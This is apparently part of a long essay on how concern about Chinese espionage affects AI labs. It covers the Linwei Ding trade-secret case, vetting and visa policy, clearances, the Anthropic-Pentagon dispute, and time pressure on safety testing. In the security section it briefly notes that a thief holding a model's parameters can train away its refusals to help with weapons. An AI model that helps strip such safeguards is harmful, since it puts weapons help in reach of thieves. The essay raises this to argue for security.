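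His example of a spy inside a company is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says Ding began copying confidential files in May 2022. He pasted text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that, by the prosecutors' count, he had moved 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages by the following spring. The trade secrets concerned Google's chips, networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but did not include a trained model.

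While he was copying the files, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up and began setting up another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

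Economic espionage is the more serious crime, and prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven economic espionage convictions on 20 August for lack of evidence. At an earlier hearing, the judge had said that Ding's dealings with Chinese state bodies dated from the autumn of 2023 and could not easily show what Ding had intended when he finished uploading the files in April.

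Judge Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the secrets to anyone, The Wire China noted. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, the government proved the theft but did not prove a link to a foreign state.

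On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Anthony Levandowski, who took secrets from Google's self-driving car project and later worked for Uber, had earlier received 18 months, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. No foreign government was involved in his case. Judges weigh many factors, so the comparison is rough, but Google would clearly have to guard its files against its own employees even if China had no spies.

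The US government continued to treat Ding's case as a matter of foreign policy. In October, it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He was appealing his remaining convictions at the time, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding's case is strong evidence that one employee with simple methods can take a great deal from a rich and careful company, but weak evidence about Chinese intelligence. Before the judge's ruling, a former CIA officer told senators that an engineer had stolen AI secrets for China and then used them to build a company, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*. The evidence at trial was that Ding had founded a company and promised investors a supercomputer.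 But a competent spy would leave much less of a trail, so the absence of a proven case isn't very reassuring.

### Suspicion and vetting

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018, a broad campaign against Chinese theft of American research that aimed to prosecute economic spies and people who stole trade secrets. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review published a database of the 77 cases its journalists could find, which had more than 150 defendants. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. By then, about a quarter of all defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial, although many of the others were abroad or awaiting trial.

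Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. A growing share concerned "research integrity", which usually meant an academic was accused of failing to tell a university or funding body about links with China. Some of these cases ended without a conviction. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, after a jury could not agree on a verdict. An FBI agent admitted at the trial that he had passed on false information about Hu.

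The Initiative also caught real spies, including Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security who tried to obtain jet engine technology from GE Aviation. American agents lured him to Belgium, and a court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Investigators built the case on what Xu did, whereas many of the academic cases began with a scientist's connections.

When the Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022, Matthew Olsen, the head of its national security division, said he had found no sign that prejudice had driven the prosecutions. But he accepted that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with Chinese ties differently.

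Yu Xie and colleagues measured that perception in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Between December 2021 and March 2022, they surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent who had tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities:

- 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers.
- 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States.
- 42 per cent were afraid of conducting research.
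- 45 per cent of those who had won federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them.
- 89 per cent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

The survey has several weaknesses. It went out through the Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the Initiative, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to reply. No earlier survey exists for comparison, and anti-Asian violence during the pandemic could explain some of the fear. People who think about leaving often stay. But even if scientists who felt unsafe had been twice as likely to reply as those who felt safe, the true share who felt unsafe would still be about 56 per cent.

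Xie and colleagues also examined the affiliations on more than 2.3 million scientific papers and found that moves from the United States to China had risen steadily. Because the rise began years before the Initiative, better jobs and funding in China must account for part of it.

The best-documented cases of security warnings leading to lost jobs are in medical research. In 2016, the FBI alerted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to a breach of confidentiality in its reviews of grant applications. From 2018, the NIH wrote to universities about scientists whose foreign links worried it. By early 2023, it had raised concerns about 246 scientists, of whom 103 had lost their jobs, according to Science magazine. Some 81 per cent of the scientists identified as Asian. Some had hidden second salaries or laboratories, so the 103 include justified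 dismissals as well as unfair ones. The NIH is still involved in such work. The House Select Committee on China's *Protecting American Innovation, The Federal Research Security Enterprise* (2026) shows that the NIH, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation sent witnesses to a July 2026 hearing on research security.

Much less is public about AI companies. In October 2023, the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand security services appeared together in Silicon Valley to warn about Chinese theft. Ken McCallum of MI5 told people working on advanced technology that "geopolitics is interested in you, even if you're not interested in geopolitics". In June 2024, the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff because of the risk of Chinese espionage. The warning may have contributed, but Ding's arrest in March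 2024 would have given Google a good reason anyway.

At a June 2026 hearing, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, urged Congress to revive the China Initiative and to make university researchers disclose their foreign affiliations (Shedd (2026), in *Statement for the Record*). John Yang of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice asked at the same hearing for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer", according to Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*. Judge Chhabria had expressed similar doubts about Ding's prosecution in April 2025, when he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the trial go ahead and later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors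 of Chinese descent, Law360 reported.

Screening employees by origin works badly. Suppose a company has 1,000 Chinese-born employees, two of whom are spies, and its vetting catches 90 per cent of spies but wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent people. It will flag about 50 innocent employees and, on average, 1.8 spies, so roughly 97 per cent of those flagged will be innocent. The company will also miss any spy born elsewhere. Kevin Mallory, who was sentenced to 20 years in prison for passing secrets to China, was an American who had worked for the CIA.

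Suspicion can also drive people away without any investigation. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 after less than a year, wrote that the company's hostile statements about China made up about 40 per cent of his reasons for leaving. China did not gain a researcher from his departure, since he moved to another Western laboratory.

### Travel, visas and collaboration

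Governments restrict movement in both directions. Since 2020, the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it thinks support China's military. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later, President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, so doctoral students choosing where to spend five years could not rely on either statement.

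Official concern about espionage explains those visa rules, but not every barrier to foreign researchers. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which AI companies use to hire foreign engineers. He justified the fee mainly as a way to protect American workers' jobs, and it applies to Indians and Canadians as much as to Chinese people.

China seems to be worried about losing secrets too. The Information, an American technology news site, reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had been told they could not travel abroad freely and that the company's parent was holding their passports. The Wall Street Journal had reported shortly before that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that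 the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. There was a precedent for such a detention in 2018, when Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou of Huawei at American request.

Chinese officials have since gone further with at least one company. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, had moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Beijing, which was reviewing the sale, had stopped two of the founders from leaving China. The dispute was about losing a company and its technology to a foreign buyer, and no public evidence links it to an intelligence assessment. Chinese engineers have few safe ways to complain, so foreign journalists may be hearing about only a small part of the problem.

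So far, established Chinese researchers have mostly stayed in the United States. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, looked up 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and 10 were at Chinese ones. An exodus of top researchers caused by fear would probably show up in those figures.

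The figures for newcomers are worse. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89 per cent since 2017. The figure covers all nationalities, and the causes include visa rules, the pandemic and better jobs elsewhere. A researcher with a house and a green card may put up with suspicion that would lead a 22-year-old to choose Singapore or stay in Beijing.

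China also needs returning researchers less than it once did. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and only about a quarter had ever held an American affiliation. Tighter American visa rules would not have kept most of these people from building DeepSeek's models, and might have persuaded a few more to stay in China.

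### Secrecy and clearances

AI laboratories were becoming more secretive before agencies began briefing them. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its advantage over competitors. Commercial rivalry is enough to explain such a delay, since one competitor, OpenAI, had built its products on an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017.

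The foreign threat probably has more influence on how closely companies guard their buildings and computers. In 2024, OpenAI staff admitted to the o1 model project had to confirm that a colleague had also been admitted before discussing it. The company later added fingerprint checks and kept sensitive systems off the internet. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI sped up these changes after DeepSeek released R1, because OpenAI believed DeepSeek had copied its models.

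A domestic scandal can have the same effect. In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who said companies needed tighter controls on what employees can access. A company would want such controls no matter who the recordings were for.

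Security clearances are a bigger change, because a government agency decides who gets one. American clearance holders must report foreign travel and close contacts with foreigners, and for the rest of their lives they must submit some of their writing for review. Non-citizens generally cannot get a clearance. Investigators also treat close relatives in a country such as China as a possible means of pressure on an applicant, so a naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may wait much longer for a clearance than a colleague with parents in Ohio.

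Those rules could disadvantage a large part of the field. According to MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, people with first degrees from Chinese universities made up 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than those with American degrees. If frontier laboratories come to need cleared staff for secret briefings and classified contracts, some of their best researchers could plausibly be excluded from meetings about their own work. Companies do not publish how many employees hold clearances, so outsiders cannot tell to what extent this has happened.

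Staff can also get into trouble for taking the threat more seriously than their managers do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had written to its board that the company's security was too weak to keep out Chinese spies. He said the personnel department told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him for raising security concerns. Both complaints could be right, since a company can have weak security and also tolerate careless talk about Chinese colleagues.

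### Military and intelligence work

In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google responded by letting the contract lapse and promising not to build AI for weapons. The next year General Joseph Dunford, America's most senior military officer, told senators that Google's work in China was indirectly helping the Chinese military, which was uncomfortable for Google because it had just turned the Pentagon down.

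In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the change by pointing to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said democracies should lead. Neither cited an intelligence assessment. Google also had commercial reasons, since Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI were seeking defence business, and that summer the Pentagon offered four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each.

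A company can accept the China argument and still refuse some of the work, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had supplied models for classified use, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CBS News that the country had to be prepared for what China was doing and would not promise a company in writing not to defend itself.

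Dario Amodei used the same rivalry in his defence. When he refused Hegseth's terms on 26 February, he wrote that he believed in using AI to defeat "our autocratic adversaries", and that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He argued that the two excluded uses were either against democratic values or beyond what current models could do reliably. The next day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

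Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to hold to the same two limits. They thought the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement and said the agreement contained similar protections. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned a week later and said that surveillance and lethal autonomy deserved more deliberation than they had received.

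In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. They argued that the Pentagon should be restrained because punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. The Pentagon was also citing foreign rivalry, but as a reason to override a company's limits, so researchers evidently cannot decide which contracts to accept based on the rivalry alone.

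These disputes are good evidence that officials and executives use the Chinese threat to justify military work. There is no public evidence that a particular briefing changed any company's position. Researchers have far less power than they did in 2018, partly because more companies will now take a contract that another refuses.

### Speed before caution

In an AI strategy memo of January 2026, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Hegseth was instructing the military, not the laboratories, but the laboratories supply the military's models, and an engineer asked to adapt one for the Pentagon would be working for a customer who held that view.

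A Chinese release has also changed an American company's schedule. A week after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman praised the model and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He didn't need a secret briefing to learn about R1 because anyone could download it. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's staff lost any testing time as a result.

OpenAI had hurried before, when its rival was an American company. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o in May 2024, and that some complained the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI announced the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers had days for work that had once taken months, and that people familiar with the process blamed competition.

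Anthropic reasoned similarly when it weakened its safety policy in February 2026, dropping a commitment to stop training more powerful models if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were good enough. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it did not make sense to be bound alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Anthropic's closest competitors are in California and London.

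Competition among American laboratories would therefore push them to hurry even if China had no AI industry. The Chinese threat probably makes that pressure harder to resist, because an engineer who asks for two more weeks of tests can be accused of helping an adversary as well as losing customers. The race models predict that a briefing about a close rival could have this effect, and the CIA is now giving such briefings. However, no employee has publicly described a company dropping a safety test because of one.

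### When the stated threat disappears

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the atomic bomb project because he feared Hitler would get a bomb first. He thought the Allies needed one only to deter Hitler. Early in 1944, he went to Los Alamos, the project's secret laboratory in New Mexico. That March, by his account, General Leslie Groves said at a dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies.

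Late that year, James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there, told Rotblat that intelligence showed the Germans had given up their bomb project. By then, the Alsos mission had found that Germany had no bomb. Rotblat asked to go home and left on Christmas Eve. Security officers confronted Chadwick with a file accusing Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. Rotblat showed that parts of it were invented, but he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland and, he later learned, had been murdered.

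Most of what is known about Rotblat's decision to leave comes from an article he wrote in 1985, forty years later, and he may have remembered it as simpler than it was. But the records confirm that he left and that very few others did. In the article, Rotblat gave several reasons why his colleagues stayed. Many wanted to see whether the bomb would work and put off the moral questions until after the test. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

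Robert Wilson, a physicist who had organised a meeting at Los Alamos about the bomb's consequences, later said it had not occurred to him to leave when Germany surrendered. In Chicago, where the scientists had less urgent work by 1945, some 70 signed Leo Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms. Groves had the petition classified, and President Truman apparently never saw it.

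A researcher who joined an AI laboratory because of China could end up in a similar position. If a secret briefing convinced her that the best Chinese laboratory was two years behind and not trying to build superintelligence, she could resign but could not tell her colleagues why, and they would go on working under the old assumption. Most of them would probably stay even if they knew, for reasons much like those of 1944. They would still have an interesting problem, well-paid jobs and American competitors, and the government would still want the models for other things.

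Secrecy makes reassuring intelligence much less useful than alarming intelligence. An executive who hears that China is close can call for more urgency without revealing any details, but an employee who hears that China is far behind has no comparable way to slow the work down.

### Whether security duties are a fair price

Shedd wants the parameters of the best AI models to have "nuclear-level safeguards". His argument is good if the companies are right about what they are building. People who work with plutonium or dangerous viruses accept background checks and limits on what they may publish. Researchers who find such restrictions intolerable can do other research, and frontier laboratories pay well enough to make up for some inconvenience.

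Good security also protects people who care more about safety than about the race. A thief who obtains a model's parameters can train away its refusals to help with weapons. A laboratory cannot credibly promise to hold back a dangerous model if it cannot keep its models from thieves. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out five levels of protection, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. It recommended reducing the number of people and systems that can reach the parameters, which helps against spies of any nationality.

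However, security rules burden some researchers more than others. Requiring all staff to use a monitored computer affects them about equally, but treating relatives in China as a security risk ends some people's careers and doesn't affect others at all. Nuclear scientists also knew when they applied that they would work under government security, while many AI researchers joined companies that promised to publish their work. And a laboratory that serves hundreds of millions of customers cannot be as isolated as Los Alamos was, so strict duties for its staff may protect less than they seem to.

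Driving researchers away can also harm the country trying to protect itself. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military during the Second World War. In 1950 the government withdrew his clearance over alleged communist links, which it never proved in court. It held him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. Cases this damaging are rare, but one or two can set a country back more than most spies could by stealing its secrets.

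The fairest security rules depend on what a person can access rather than where they were born. A laboratory can require two people to approve any copying of a model's parameters, record who opens which files, and investigate large transfers. It can also give anyone under suspicion a chance to respond. Rotblat had that chance, but many of the scientists in the NIH cases say they did not. An alert on bulk uploads to personal accounts could have caught Ding in 2022 without Google needing to know his nationality.
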